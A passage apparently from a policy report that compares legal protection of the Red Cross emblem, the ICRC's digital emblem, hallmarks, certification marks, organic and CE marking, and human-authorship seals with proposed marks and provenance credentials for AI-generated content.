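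The dispute began when the American Red Cross, starting in 2005, licensed four companies to sell goods under its name and emblem. One of them, Water-Jel, sold a hand sanitizer and promised the charity 5 percent of the purchase price. Johnson & Johnson sued in August 2007, and the charity's president called the lawsuit "obscene", according to JURIST's *Johnson & Johnson sues Red Cross for trademark infringement* (2007). Johnson & Johnson relied partly on an 1895 agreement with the charity. According to Medical Device Daily's description, which is based on the lawsuit, the charity had agreed that only the company could use the sign as a trademark on medicines, surgical supplies and chemicals.

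On 14 May 2008, in *Johnson & Johnson et al v. The American National Red Cross*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the charity on the main question. Johnson & Johnson accepted that 18 U.S.C. 706 did not stop the American Red Cross itself from trading under the emblem, but argued that the charity's licensees were breaking the law because they were neither its employees nor its agents. Rakoff answered that permission to use a sign commercially is of little use if nobody else may take part. On the company's reading, a shop that advertised a donation to the Red Cross for every sale would commit a crime. Johnson & Johnson had run such a promotion in 1986, giving the charity five cents for each coupon.

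Whether the charity had breached the Geneva Convention was a harder question. Article 44 allows National Societies to use the emblem for their other peacetime activities if these conform to the principles of the International Red Cross Conferences, and the parties disagreed about what those principles were. The official commentary warns that selling objects with a red cross on them lowers the emblem's standing, and asks how anyone could restrain commercial interests if the emblem's "natural guardians" were reckless with it. Rakoff concluded that the commentary strongly discourages such fundraising but does not forbid it. He added that even a breach would not have won the case for Johnson & Johnson, because the company had not shown that the charity was passing off its goods as Johnson & Johnson's or that the public saw the emblem mainly as a Johnson & Johnson mark.

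The charity counterclaimed that Johnson & Johnson had gone beyond its exception by selling emergency kits that included light sticks and refrigerator magnets. It cited a ruling about Olympic trademarks to argue that courts should read such exceptions narrowly. Rakoff disagreed. He found that the kits belonged to the same class of goods as the company's old first-aid kits, and said a stricter rule would have required it to keep selling "cat gut ligatures and kidney plasters."

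The licensees' counterclaims and three claims about contracts were still due for trial, but the parties settled in June 2008. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Red Cross and Johnson & Johnson Agree to End Logo Battle* (2008) reports that the settlement came after the ruling in the charity's favour. Rakoff's opinion is a trial court's reading of an American statute, so it has limited weight elsewhere.

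The case shows a gap in the emblem model that matters for AI marks. American law strictly limits outsiders' use of the sign but, on Rakoff's reading, lets the authorised organisation license it to anyone, restrained only by its own judgement. The ICRC's study accepts that the Movement has a special responsibility not to erode the emblem's protective value, and relying on a charity to restrain itself is at least plausible. But if an industry body owned a reserved AI icon, its members would be among the businesses that wanted to display it, and a law that punished only unauthorised use could not stop the body from authorising too much.

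### Pharmacies and battlefields

Stacy and colleagues' evidence mostly supports Gillard's criticism that governments police pharmacies' use of the emblem more than its misuse in war, which can get people killed. The courts in their survey dealt with company logos, donation bins and the occasional private ambulance. The written law generally sets much heavier penalties for wartime misuse, though many countries lack an official with a clear duty to step in.

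Part of the explanation is probably practical. A pharmacy has an address, an owner and often a trademark application that an examiner can refuse before anyone sees the sign. In a war, the authority that should stop the misuse may belong to the side that benefits from it. Criminal trials also come too late to stop it. Gillard points out that the law of war requires supervision to stop abuse as it happens, but most guidance on the emblem deals with legal measures instead.

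Governments also weaken the emblem. A 1968 international convention on road signs recommends marking first-aid stations with the red cross or red crescent, and the survey found such signs in 14 of the 23 countries. The ICRC considers this incompatible with the Geneva rules. The American Red Cross was stricter. It refused when the US highway safety agency asked to use the emblem for ambulances, so the agency adopted the blue "star of life", which it registered as a trademark in 1977. Ambulances therefore still got a mark, and in the United States they now have to meet a federal specification to display it, so their right to use it can be checked.

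The criticism is strongest for civilian hospitals. Gillard notes that armed forces have sometimes punished their own members for misusing the emblem. Peacetime policing is meant to keep soldiers from thinking of the red cross as a shop sign, but nobody in the survey measured whether it does. If the effect is small, the effort spent policing pharmacies is largely wasted.

Enforcers of a law on AI marks would also be tempted to pursue the easy cases, because a small publisher with the wrong icon on its website is easier to find and fine than someone running an anonymous account from abroad. The number of penalties could then make the law look successful even if it had hardly affected the people who make convincing fakes. The law's drafters would have to decide in advance who investigates serious cases and give them the means to do so quickly.

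Gillard wants governments to name the authorities that permit and supervise use of the red cross emblem in wartime, and armed forces to write procedures for responding to abuse as it occurs. She asks the same of armed groups, which have a duty to supervise the emblem in areas they control. In Aleppo, clinics that the Syrian state had authorised kept displaying it after the Free Syrian Army took over the area. She suggests that if the warring sides agree to let a neutral body examine allegations of misuse, that body could also help stop it.

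## The Red Cross's digital emblem

Since 2020 the ICRC has been working on a digital emblem, an equivalent of the red cross that computers can read. A pilot can see the red cross on a hospital roof, but a hacker who reaches the hospital's servers from another country cannot. The digital emblem closely resembles a protected AI mark because it would combine a sign whose use treaties already restrict with the kind of digital signature that provenance credentials use.

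### Why a server needs an emblem

The law of war protects a hospital's computers as well as its wards. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, explain in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that a warring party breaks that law if it deletes or encrypts patient data or interferes with medical equipment. But attackers may not know which machines belong to a hospital.

The ICRC report *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* (Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical army that writes malware to disrupt the software its enemy uses to manage military supplies. While scouting, the army's hackers find that a hospital runs the same software. If the hospital's systems have a digital emblem, the programmers can make the malware skip every machine that has one. Without an emblem, the malware may spread into the hospital even though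 nobody meant to attack it.

The report acknowledges that the emblem would mainly help attackers who want to obey the law, though it might deter a few others. This limits its use against the attacks aid organisations suffer. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) describes the 2022 intrusion into ICRC servers that held personal data on more than 515,000 people. It also quotes Stéphane Duguin of the Geneva foundation Protect.ngo, who divides the attackers into criminals who extort ransoms indiscriminately and states that oppose an organisation's work. Such states already know whom they are attacking, so better identification would not deter them.

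### From a study to a prototype

For the 2022 report, the ICRC and the Australian Red Cross consulted 44 experts from 16 countries, including former military hackers. A majority thought the likely benefits of a digital emblem outweighed the risks. Matthew Smith, a computer scientist who worked on the study, normally tries to make life difficult for attackers, but he had to make the emblem easy for them to use (University of Bonn, 2022).

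On 31 October 2024, the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted Resolution 2 by consensus. The conference brings together Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations and the 196 states party to the Geneva Conventions. The resolution calls on warring parties to respect medical services in their digital activities too. On the digital emblem, it only encourages the ICRC to keep consulting states about developing and possibly using it, so governments have supported the project but have not yet recognised the emblem.

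Ermert reports in *DIEM* that, days later, a dispute over who should benefit held up the technical work at a Dublin meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open community that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Red Cross representatives wanted other groups to handle users whom international law does not protect. Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, an internet infrastructure organisation, replied that the IETF writes standards that work for everyone, not for individual organisations. Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union raised the more basic question of whether an emblem on a secure connection protects the domain, the data passing through, or the computer. Someone who sees a "cr" icon on a collage has similar trouble telling which parts of the picture the credential covers.

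The IETF working group started in July 2025, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, is working on standards in parallel. NATO helped test a prototype in a military exercise that year, according to *The Digital Emblem*, a conference talk summary by the prototype's lead designer (Linker, 2026). On 9 July 2026 the ICRC launched phase II of the project, which will test and refine the prototype over several years. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) lists the Swiss and Saudi governments and Microsoft among the partners.

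### Who signs and who vouches for the signer

The *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) defines the prototype, called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM). An emblem is a short statement that lists the internet addresses it covers and its start and end dates, and usually names the organisation responsible. That organisation, such as a hospital, signs the statement with its private key. The specification's example is valid for about a month. An emblem can also state whether its purpose is protective or indicative, the same distinction that applies to the physical emblem.

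The hospital's signature alone proves little, since a tank factory could sign a similar statement. ADEM therefore adds endorsements. An authority, such as a government or non-governmental organisation, signs a second statement confirming that a particular key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital is entitled to issue emblems. The authority can limit its endorsement. If a health ministry endorsed the hospital only for the addresses of its patient-record servers, an emblem the hospital signed for an army network would fail the check.

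Organisations must also enter their main keys in certificate transparency logs, the public registers that record website certificates. This stops an organisation from showing different keys to different people or later denying that it used a key, which would help anyone investigating a false emblem.

An attacker's software first checks the emblem's signature, dates and any limits, then whether the key belongs to the organisation's web address, and finally whether an outside authority has endorsed it. It then assigns one of eight grades. The lowest is for an emblem with no signature, and the highest is for one endorsed by an authority whose key the attacker already trusts. Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem signed only with an unfamiliar key, unless the attacker can confirm the key some other way. The design still allows such emblems for emergencies, when a field hospital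 can announce a key but has no time to arrange the rest.

Unlike Content Credentials, ADEM has no single trust list. Each attacker decides which authorities to trust, and Linker suggests that a military unit might use the keys of its own state and its allies. D'Cunha and Vignati defend this decentralisation by arguing that no central body controls the physical emblem either. Two countries at war would also be unlikely to accept one list. However, a hospital endorsed only by its own government may get a lower grade from the enemy, whose opinion matters most. Endorsements from neutral bodies would help, but someone has to provide them. According to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026), one question left for phase II is who could certify that an organisation is humanitarian.

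### Why the check must be undetectable

Soldiers can look at a painted cross through binoculars without the hospital knowing, but most ways of inspecting a computer online leave a trace. If checking for a digital emblem alerted the target, a military could put emblems on its own machines, or watch for checks on a hospital's, to get warning of an attack. Attackers would then stop checking, and the emblem would be useless.

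The ICRC therefore asks that attackers be able to check for an emblem without being detected, which D'Cunha and Vignati call covert inspection and the IETF group calls undetectable validation. One way to allow this is to publish emblems in the domain name system, the directory that computers consult constantly for ordinary reasons. A lookup made through a large shared server is difficult to trace to one person. The IETF group's July requirements draft, *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), accepts that an attacker may sometimes hide in a large enough crowd of other users. It requires each design to state who could detect a check and under what conditions.

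AI marks raise a milder form of the same issue. A viewer can usually check a signed record inside a file on their own computer, but uploading a witness's video to a company's watermark detector reveals to the company that the uploader has it, so a human rights investigator might reasonably decide not to upload it. If a law on AI marks relied on people checking them, it would be worth requiring a private way to check.

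### Withdrawing an emblem and proving it was there

Fainchtein and colleagues describe three roles. An authorising entity grants permission to use the emblem, an issuer puts it on a machine that the issuer controls, and a validator checks the emblem. For the Red Cross emblems, the authorising entity must be a state, another party to the conflict, or some other body competent under international law. The validator will typically be an armed force.

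Any authorisation system must deal with stolen keys, for example by revoking credentials or making them expire quickly. Quick expiry suits a server, which can fetch a new emblem every month. A photograph has to remain checkable for decades, so short-lived certificates work for it only if the record also proves when the photograph was signed.

The draft also requires that issuers can remove these emblems. The aim is that nobody can find out afterwards whether a particular machine ever had one, so letting an emblem expire isn't enough. The draft leaves it to a hospital to judge whether its emblem is attracting attacks. Removal is a safety feature here, as it is for newsrooms that strip credentials to protect a source, although people tend to treat removing AI marks as the offence.

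Removal makes it harder to hold attackers to account. If a hospital can take its emblem down without trace, an attacker can claim that it was never there. Fainchtein and colleagues sketch three levels of what they call proof of presence, as a possible extension to the standard:

- The emblem was available and verifiable at the time of the attack.
- The attacker also obtained it.
- The attacker also verified it.

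The digital emblem is designed so that a hospital cannot detect an attacker checking for it, and therefore cannot prove that the attacker obtained it. Only the attacker can prove that it verified the emblem. A prosecutor would usually have to show that the emblem was available and argue that the attacker should have checked for it. In a case about a stripped AI label, a dated copy of the original credential, held by someone other than the defendant, could prove that the label was once there.

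The draft briefly mentions the press as another possible user. Journalists in war zones already wear markings that show they are not combatants, and a digital version would mark equipment that belongs to the press. Ermert reports that Mike Christie, who was in charge of editorial safety at Reuters until 2023, argued for this at the IETF group's first meeting. Fainchtein and colleagues leave open who would authorise a journalist's emblem. If governments did, they could refuse it to reporters they dislike. Even a well-run press emblem would concern only the safety of a newspaper's server and would not be evidence that the photographs stored there are genuine.

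### False protection and soft targets

Critics fear that armies will use the emblem to hide military systems. Rodenhäuser and colleagues answer that the painted cross carries the same risk and that many countries' laws already prohibit misuse, but they admit that the speed and reach of computer networks may create new forms of misuse. Signatures protect against the simplest form, in which someone without authorisation invents an emblem, but they do much less against a dishonest organisation that has a valid one.

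*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work against ADEM. The people running a network give a military computer the internet address that a hospital's emblem covers, or route the military computer's traffic through the hospital's machine. In both cases the attacker finds a real emblem with a valid signature and spares the military computer. The ICRC's report had already noted the rerouting trick. It resembles pointing a camera that signs its pictures at a screen showing an AI-generated image, in that the signature is valid but the situation is staged.

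Their alternative ties the emblem to a secure area inside the protected device's processor, which produces fresh proof during each encrypted connection. An attacker must break into the device before checking whether the proof comes from the same machine. The prototype added about 144 milliseconds per connection. Liskij and colleagues concede that researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from such secure areas, and anyone who did so could clone the emblem. The scheme also needs suitable hardware in every protected device, which could be a serious obstacle for hospitals in poor countries. The ICRC report calls for a cheap emblem that works almost anywhere, and Duguin already worries that some organisations could not afford the simpler version. ADEM's specification instead requires issuers to mark only systems used solely for protected purposes, and leaves it to the law to punish violations.

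The other fear is that an emblem would lead criminals to vulnerable targets. The ICRC answers that skilled attackers can already identify a hospital online, so the added risk from them may be small, but it concedes that less skilled attackers might find victims they would otherwise have missed. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told Swissinfo that people may have had the same worry about military ambulances in 1864, and that the emblem made them safer. The comparison is encouraging but not strong evidence. Armies wanted the enemy to spare their own ambulances, whereas a ransom gang has no hospitals of its own to protect. The Danish medics in Afghanistan who were advised to hide the emblem faced an enemy more like the gang. Gisel says that "time will tell". The right to remove the emblem is a more convincing reply, because it lets each hospital act on its own experience.

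### A protected status without a protected sign

Like the painted cross, the digital emblem only signals a duty that already exists, as Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* acknowledges. AI marks have no such duty behind them. Anyone who verifies a photograph's credential is free to ignore it, and the photograph has no legal status that others must respect. Copying ADEM's signatures and endorsements would thus give AI marks the emblem's technology but not its legal force. Legislators would first have to decide what duties people have toward marked content, such as a duty on platforms to keep its credential.

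Even with the duty in place, the digital emblem needs legal recognition. The treaty bans on misuse cover the emblems and signals that the treaties define, and Gisel says the law will have to define the digital emblem before those bans, and the duty of states to suppress abuse, can fully apply to it. This gap matters most for the misuse that critics fear, such as an army hiding a supply server behind a false emblem. That army might escape the rule on perfidy, as an ambulance crew that conceals ammunition does.

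States have two main ways to bring the digital emblem into treaty law. They can revise Annex I of the 1977 protocol, which they last amended in 1993 and which already sets technical rules for the flashing blue light on medical aircraft. Negotiating a new protocol, as they did for the red crystal in 2005, would take longer. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust*, a summary of a 2025 conference session, also lists unilateral declarations by states and special agreements between warring parties, which could be quicker but would bind only those who made them. Whichever they choose, each country would still have to write the emblem into its own law.

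The ICRC intends to finish the technical standards first and then work with states on the legal form. That order lets governments legislate for a design that engineers have tested and avoids writing a flawed one into a treaty. The drawback is that hospitals may begin to display emblems during a period of several years when the penalties for forging one remain uncertain.

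## Hallmarks, certification marks and seals for human-made work

Few shoppers can tell silver from plate, or an organic tomato from an ordinary one, so they rely on marks, which dishonest sellers have a reason to fake. Commercial law dealt with this problem long before the Red Cross existed. An English statute of 1300 required goldsmiths to have their silver tested and stamped. These marks resemble AI labels more closely than the red cross does, because they describe a product's origin or quality. They also depend more than the red cross does on whether anyone has checked the claim behind the mark.

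### Hallmarks

A hallmark is a set of small stamps that shows the purity of a precious metal. Under the UK's *Hallmarking Act 1973*, a maker registers a personal stamp, the sponsor's mark, with an assay office, which tests metal, and then submits each article to the office. If every part reaches the minimum purity, the office must strike its own mark and a purity mark. The British Hallmarking Council, which supervises the offices, can overrule an unreasonable refusal. With some exemptions, a trader who describes an unmarked article as gold or silver commits an offence.

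Several of the Act's offences have a close digital equivalent:

| Offence | State of mind in the text | Nearest misuse of an AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Removing, altering or defacing a mark without an assay office's written consent (section 5) | None mentioned | Stripping |
| Making a counterfeit mark (section 6) | Intent to defraud or deceive | Forging |
| Removing a mark to put it on another article (section 6) | Intent to transfer the mark | Copying a watermark from one picture into another |
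| Possessing an article with a counterfeit mark (section 6) | Knowledge or belief that it is counterfeit | Keeping fakes with forged credentials |

The section 6 offences carry up to ten years in prison. Section 5 is more relevant to AI labels and credentials because it bans removing a hallmark, whereas emblem laws generally don't ban removal. The ban covers private owners as well as traders, although anyone may batter a hallmarked item into scrap.

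The rule requiring consent to alter hallmarked silver would be hard to apply to provenance credentials. People seldom alter silver and can send it to an assay office when they do, whereas platforms strip credentials constantly. A newspaper that removes credentials to protect a source should also not have to tell an official which photograph is sensitive.

Altering the metal itself also requires consent, and an article altered without it counts as unhallmarked even if the stamps remain. But the Act allows small additions to older pieces, such as up to five grams of silver on a silver article, if the addition is no more than half the article's weight. Lawmakers could set a similar allowance for photographs, so that a rally picture with a paper cup erased from its edge would not get the same label as a wholly synthetic image. However, the importance of an edit is much harder to measure than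 the weight of silver.

Hallmarking law is a poor guide to false AI labelling. The Act treats a false description of purity in advertising as misleading unless it understates the purity. The exception suits gold, because a buyer who pays for 9-carat and gets 18-carat has no complaint, but a witness whose real video is labelled as AI has a serious one. The rule that an assay office must pay damages if it cancels a genuine mark without reasonable cause is more useful here. A comparable rule for platforms would give photographers a remedy when a platform wrongly labels their work.

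Local weights and measures authorities must enforce the Act, and the Council and the assay offices may also enforce it. Naming these enforcers avoids the confusion researchers found in many countries' emblem laws about which agencies are responsible.

### Certification marks

A hallmark comes from an office with statutory powers, but a private organisation can create something similar by registering a certification mark. This is a type of trademark that its owner lets others use on goods or services that meet the owner's standard. The US Patent and Trademark Office's guide *Certification mark applications* gives the example of a dishwasher with two marks. The LG logo identifies the brand, while the Energy Star logo shows that the machine met efficiency standards set by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which does not itself sell dishwashers.

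The owner of a certification mark has to disclose the standard behind it. An American applicant files a copy with the trademark office. In the European Union (2025), the applicant must submit regulations that name the authorised users and the certified characteristics, explain how the certifying body will test those characteristics and supervise the mark, and set out the sanctions for misuse. The EU trademark office, EUIPO, accepts a general description of the characteristics that refers to a published standard for the technical detail.

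Both systems also keep the certifier out of the market it certifies. The owner of a US certification mark may not produce or sell the certified goods, and the owner of an EU certification mark may not run a business that supplies goods or services of that kind. The law firm Finnegan explains that an owner who set the standard and also sold goods under it would compromise the standard's integrity. This rule would partly close the licensing gap that the Johnson & Johnson case exposed. But it does not necessarily bind the owner's members, so a trade association whose members want to display an AI icon could set up a separate body to own it.

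Certification marks differ from the red cross most in who may use them. Nobody may display the red cross unless the law allows it, whereas an American owner can lose a certification mark for discriminating against anyone who meets the standard. The EU's articles on certification marks contain no such rule. Even in the United States, owners sometimes turn qualified applicants away. *Missing the (Certification) Mark* (Rubin, 2019) describes how Alaska, fearing the loss of federal funding, withheld its "Alaska Grown" mark from cannabis growers whose plants were grown, harvested and sold in the state. The certifier of an AI icon might come under similar pressure to refuse a publisher whom a government or a large donor disliked.

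### How an owner loses the mark

The U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration* allows anyone who believes a registration harms them to petition for its cancellation, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can do the same. A certification mark has four special grounds for cancellation, available at any time:

- The owner does not control the use of the mark, or cannot legitimately do so.
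- The owner produces or markets the certified goods or services.
- The owner allows people to use the mark for purposes other than certification.
- The owner discriminates when refusing to certify, or to go on certifying, someone who meets the standard.

EU law similarly allows a certification mark to be revoked if its owner fails to take reasonable steps against improper use, or uses the mark in a way that makes it liable to mislead the public about its meaning. This gives private certifiers a reason to police their marks that a state agency may lack. But revocation also takes the mark away from honest users, and it leaves the logos already printed on their products without a certifier behind them.

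An applicant can also fail to register a certification mark because the public uses the word as the general name for a product. *Certification Mark Pitfalls* (Heavner and Segers, 2025) compares two American disputes over this. Swiss and French producers tried to register "Gruyere", but a federal appeals court agreed in 2023 that Americans understand the word as a type of cheese. Federal food rules let makers use the name for cheese from anywhere, and importers had brought in hundreds of thousands of pounds of gruyere from outside the region. The Mexican body that regulates tequila won its dispute in 2017. Federal rules already reserved the name for Mexican spirits, the regulator had approved the uses by other companies that were in evidence, and 55.4 percent of respondents in its survey thought that tequila was made in Mexico.

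By the same reasoning, it would be hard to trademark the plain words "AI-generated" or "written by a human". Heavner and Segers recommend a distinctive logo, and the Swiss producers did register one for their cheese. But registration would protect only the logo. If a swindler printed "100% human writing" in ordinary type, the owner of a registered seal would probably have no trademark claim. A government could reserve the words, as governments did with "Red Cross", but writers would then need permission to make a true statement about their own books.

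### Lawsuits and prosecutions

Under EU law, only the owner of a certification mark, or someone the owner specifically authorises, may sue over its misuse. The owner can also claim compensation on behalf of authorised users. A novelist with a genuine seal therefore depends on the certifier to take action against fakes.

American prosecutors can also act under the U.S. Code's *Trafficking in counterfeit goods or services*, which covers certification marks and applies even to people who sell only the counterfeit labels or stickers. The maximum penalty for an individual is ten years in prison and a $2 million fine for a first offence, and twenty years and $5 million for a second. By comparison, the maximum prison term for displaying the red cross without permission is six months.

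The conditions are stricter than those for the red cross, however. The fake must be identical or nearly identical to a registered mark, its use must be likely to confuse or deceive, and the offender must be seeking commercial advantage or financial gain. Someone who posts a fabricated atrocity video with a forged seal for political reasons would normally not be covered.

Under another exception, a mark is not counterfeit if the maker had permission to use it on that type of goods when making them. This makes sense for a factory that produces more handbags than its contract allows, but it might also protect an author who lied to get a licence for a human-authorship seal, since the author did have permission. Prosecutors could still consider fraud, but the heaviest penalties seem better suited to outsiders who copy a seal than to licensees who lie to get one.

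### Policing the USDA Organic seal

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs one of the better-documented enforcement programmes for such a mark. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards*, the USDA enforces the organic rules with private certifiers it accredits to inspect farms and businesses.

Tucker (2026) reports in *National Organic Program (NOP) Update* that the programme received 755 complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, resolved 700 cases and imposed more than $845,000 in civil penalties. The penalties averaged about $1,200 per resolved case, although the programme concentrated them on repeat offenders and on high-value or heavily reported cases. About two-thirds of the complaints concerned purely American targets.

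Much of the work of enforcing the organic seal is checking paperwork at the border. Every organic shipment into the United States needs an electronic import certificate, which officials compare with customs filings. Certifiers issued about 300,000 of these certificates between March 2024 and early December 2025. USDA's *Organic Insider* describes two shipments of pea protein at the port of Long Beach. One displayed the organic seal but had neither a certified importer nor a valid certificate, and the other tested positive for a prohibited substance. Customs officers refused both, more than 21 tons in all, and the exporter's certification was suspended. Officials can stop a shipment that lacks a valid certificate without testing it, but a valid certificate does not prove that food is organic.

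The programme also publishes fraudulent organic certificates so that buyers can recognise them, much as a certificate authority publishes revocations. In 2025 it worked with customs to divert about 12,000 metric tons of goods, worth roughly $7.7 million, from the organic trade into the conventional market. Diversion suits the offence well because it removes the false claim but still lets the owner sell the food as conventional.

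Most complaints do not lead to punishment. The Packer's *USDA reports organic integrity investigations down by 25% in 2022* quotes a spokesperson as saying that 82 percent of the cases completed that year ended with no violation found or with the business complying voluntarily or through a settlement. Nearly 60 percent of complaints concerned businesses with no certification. USDA's *Settlement Agreements* shows that the department was still posting new agreements in October 2026. Like the British Red Cross with its letters, the department enforces its rules mostly by persuading people who have a business to protect.

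The organic programme can suspend a certification or stop cargo at a port, but neither works against an anonymous account that misuses an AI icon. These methods also need staff. The National Organic Coalition's *Why NOC Weighed In on USDA's Reorganization Plan* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants a strong programme, reports that about a third of the team had left by September 2025. The published figures count complaints and cases, so they don't show how much falsely labelled organic food gets past the inspectors.

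### CE marking and European consumer law

The CE marking on toys, kettles and phone chargers is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets the EU's legal requirements. For most products, the manufacturer checks this itself and needs no outside approval to apply the mark. Some riskier products, including many medical devices, must involve an independent body. EU legislation from 2008 requires member states to act against improper use, allows criminal penalties for serious cases, and bans other markings that people might confuse with the CE mark.

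A system that initially trusts manufacturers can still catch false claims, because an inspector can buy a suspect charger and test it. Its weakness is that shoppers may mistake the mark for official approval or a sign of quality. That would be the fifth misuse, in which a genuine mark is made to imply more than it means. A self-applied AI label would have the same weakness, and an inspector could not always determine afterwards whether it was accurate.

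Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, displaying a trust mark, quality mark or equivalent without the necessary authorisation is unfair in all circumstances. An authority does not have to show that the mark misled anybody or affected a purchase. This comes close to the Geneva Convention's ban on unauthorised red crosses, which also makes the display itself unlawful.

The directive applies only to traders dealing with consumers, so it covers a bookseller who uses a fake seal but not a private citizen who posts a fake video. A copied Content Credentials icon might count as an equivalent mark if a trader put it on an advertisement. In *Labelling Deepfakes under EU Law*, Gabor argues that this directive and another on misleading advertising can oblige traders to label AI-generated content, independently of the EU's AI Act.

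The 2005 ban does not cover a company that invents its own green leaf logo and awards it to itself, because the company has not displayed anybody else's mark without permission. A 2024 directive closes this gap for sustainability labels, and member states have had to apply it since 27 September 2026. Traders may now display such a label only if it is based on a certification scheme or a public authority established it. The scheme must be open on fair terms to every trader who can meet its requirements, and an independent third party must monitor compliance. The certification-mark articles in EU law do not mention open access.

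"No AI" badges that companies design themselves resemble the leaf logos some invent to make products look environmentally friendly. The EU's 2024 rule on sustainability labels covers labels about environmental or social characteristics. A lawyer might argue that employing human writers is a social characteristic, but lawmakers clearly had in mind issues such as emissions and working conditions, so a ban on unsupported "human-made" badges would probably need its own provision.

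### What Article 6ter adds

Governments sometimes adopt their own official signs of control and warranty for metals, meat or electrical equipment. Article 6ter of the Paris Convention stops traders from registering these signs or using them as trademarks without authorisation. A state sends its sign to the World Intellectual Property Organization, which publishes it. Other countries then have twelve months to object, on grounds such as an earlier trademark in their own country.

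Article 6ter requires each country to block, under its own law, other people's trademarks that copy an official sign, but it gives the state no trademark or other property right in the sign. If the EU notified its AI icon as an official sign, a software company would have trouble registering a lookalike abroad for similar services. Article 6ter would not cover someone who pasted the icon onto a genuine photograph to discredit it, because that is not use as a trademark. An icon owned by an industry coalition would not qualify as an official sign unless a state adopted it.

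### Seals for human-made work

Several organisations have offered seals for work by people since AI systems began writing publishable prose. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, opened its scheme to members in January 2025 and later extended it to all authors with books published in the United States. Its registered certification mark has the words "Human Authored" in a circle around a human silhouette. The training company AI CERTs reports that the scheme had reached 5,000 titles from 3,000 authors by March 2026.

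To use the Authors Guild's Human Authored logo, authors sign an agreement that AI generated no more than a trivial amount of the text. They must also prove their identity, and non-members pay $10 per title, according to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*. Each title gets a registration number in a public database, and the Guild limits how many new titles an author can register in a year. Nobody reads the book for signs of AI-generated text before the author downloads the logo, and the Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for it.

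The Authors Guild allows spelling and grammar checkers but not software that rewrites whole sentences. Its rules on planning are less clear. Its definition covers only the text, yet the Guild also says that using AI to develop characters and plot falls outside the spirit of the scheme, even if the book contains no AI-generated words. A novelist who took a plot from a chatbot but wrote every sentence alone might reasonably be unsure whether the book qualified. Other rules are easier to apply, such as the one in the Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* that makes rotating the logo a breach of the licence.

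Other seals involve different amounts of checking. For books published in the United Kingdom, the Guild refers authors to the Society of Authors, whose scheme, according to AI CERTs, has a similar policy on AI use and also relies on authors' own declarations. Not By AI offers badges to creators who estimate for themselves that people made at least 90 percent of their work. Books by People asks publishers about their working practices and tests samples of their books with detection software. Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* compares such labels to the controlled designations of origin on French wine, because they add prestige as well as information. A reader who sees one of these seals on a cover cannot easily tell how, or whether, the claim was checked.

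### Whether anyone can audit human authorship

The Guild rejects the criticism that its scheme is only an honour system. It points out that authors already promise publishers that their books are original, and that publishers rely on those promises because breaking them has legal consequences. That is a fair defence, but publishers, unlike readers, know the author, often pay in instalments, and can ask to see earlier drafts. Legal consequences also follow only if somebody discovers the lie.

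Money also limits enforcement. The Guild says that enforcement can easily cost six figures. Charging the full $10 for all 5,000 of those titles would have raised $50,000, and members pay nothing.

Running every book through detection software would create a different problem, because when cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate detector will accuse many honest authors. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 registered books are secretly AI-written, and that a detector catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 18 AI-written books and 49 human-written ones, so most of the accused authors would be innocent. Someone who lightly rewrote a chatbot's draft might still escape detection.

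Organic certification suggests a better approach because inspectors look beyond the food itself. They visit the farm, trace purchases and check whether it sold more than its fields could produce. The Guild's annual limit on titles is a crude version of that last check, since an unaided author can write only so many books a year. An auditor could also pick registered authors at random, examine their notes and saved drafts, and interview them about the book.

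This would catch careless cheats, but a determined one could ask an AI system for plausible notes and a series of imperfect drafts, or retype its text over several weeks. The Leiden post also raises the objection that proving a work human would mean auditing the creative process under fixed rules about what human creativity is. Writers who keep no drafts, or who work from private diaries, would find it hardest to comply. Random audits might still be a worthwhile deterrent, provided that a missing notebook did not count as proof of cheating.

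The regulations governing use of an EU certification mark must explain how the owner will test the certified characteristic. If the owner of a human-made seal relied only on signed promises, it might struggle to meet this requirement. It could be safer certifying something narrower, such as "the author has verified their identity and signed a declaration", but that seal would be much less attractive. In the United States, a rival might argue that an owner who cannot test the goods does not control the mark, although the statute concerns control over the mark's use and does not prescribe any particular test.

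Emblem-style protection would make it riskier for outsiders to copy the seal. Copying is the easier abuse to prove, because the Guild can check whether a title is registered in its own database. The protection would do nothing about a registered author who lied. If heavier penalties made readers trust the seal more, that author would benefit as much as the honest ones.

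## Content Credentials and the C2PA trust list

Readers cannot check the promise behind a human-authorship seal on a book. Content Credentials depend less on promises, because the camera or program that produces a file also writes the record, and other people's software can detect later changes to it. But someone still has to decide whose signatures that software should accept, and C2PA, the industry body that wrote the standard, does this too.

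### How a camera builds a credential

When the photographer at the rally takes a picture, a C2PA camera records several statements about it, which the standard calls assertions. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds, and companies may add their own. Every credential needs an actions assertion, which lists events such as "created" or "edited", and a binding, which is a hash that ties the record to one file. Under C2PA's guidance for developers, an AI video generator uses the actions assertion to record that a trained algorithm made the clip.

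The camera then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with its private key. If the newspaper's picture desk later crops the photograph, its editing software adds a new credential that records the crop and names the original as the "parent". Each further edit can add another credential to this chain. However, according to C2PA's *FAQs*, fully checking an earlier credential requires the earlier file. Without that file, a viewer learns only that some earlier software checked the credential.

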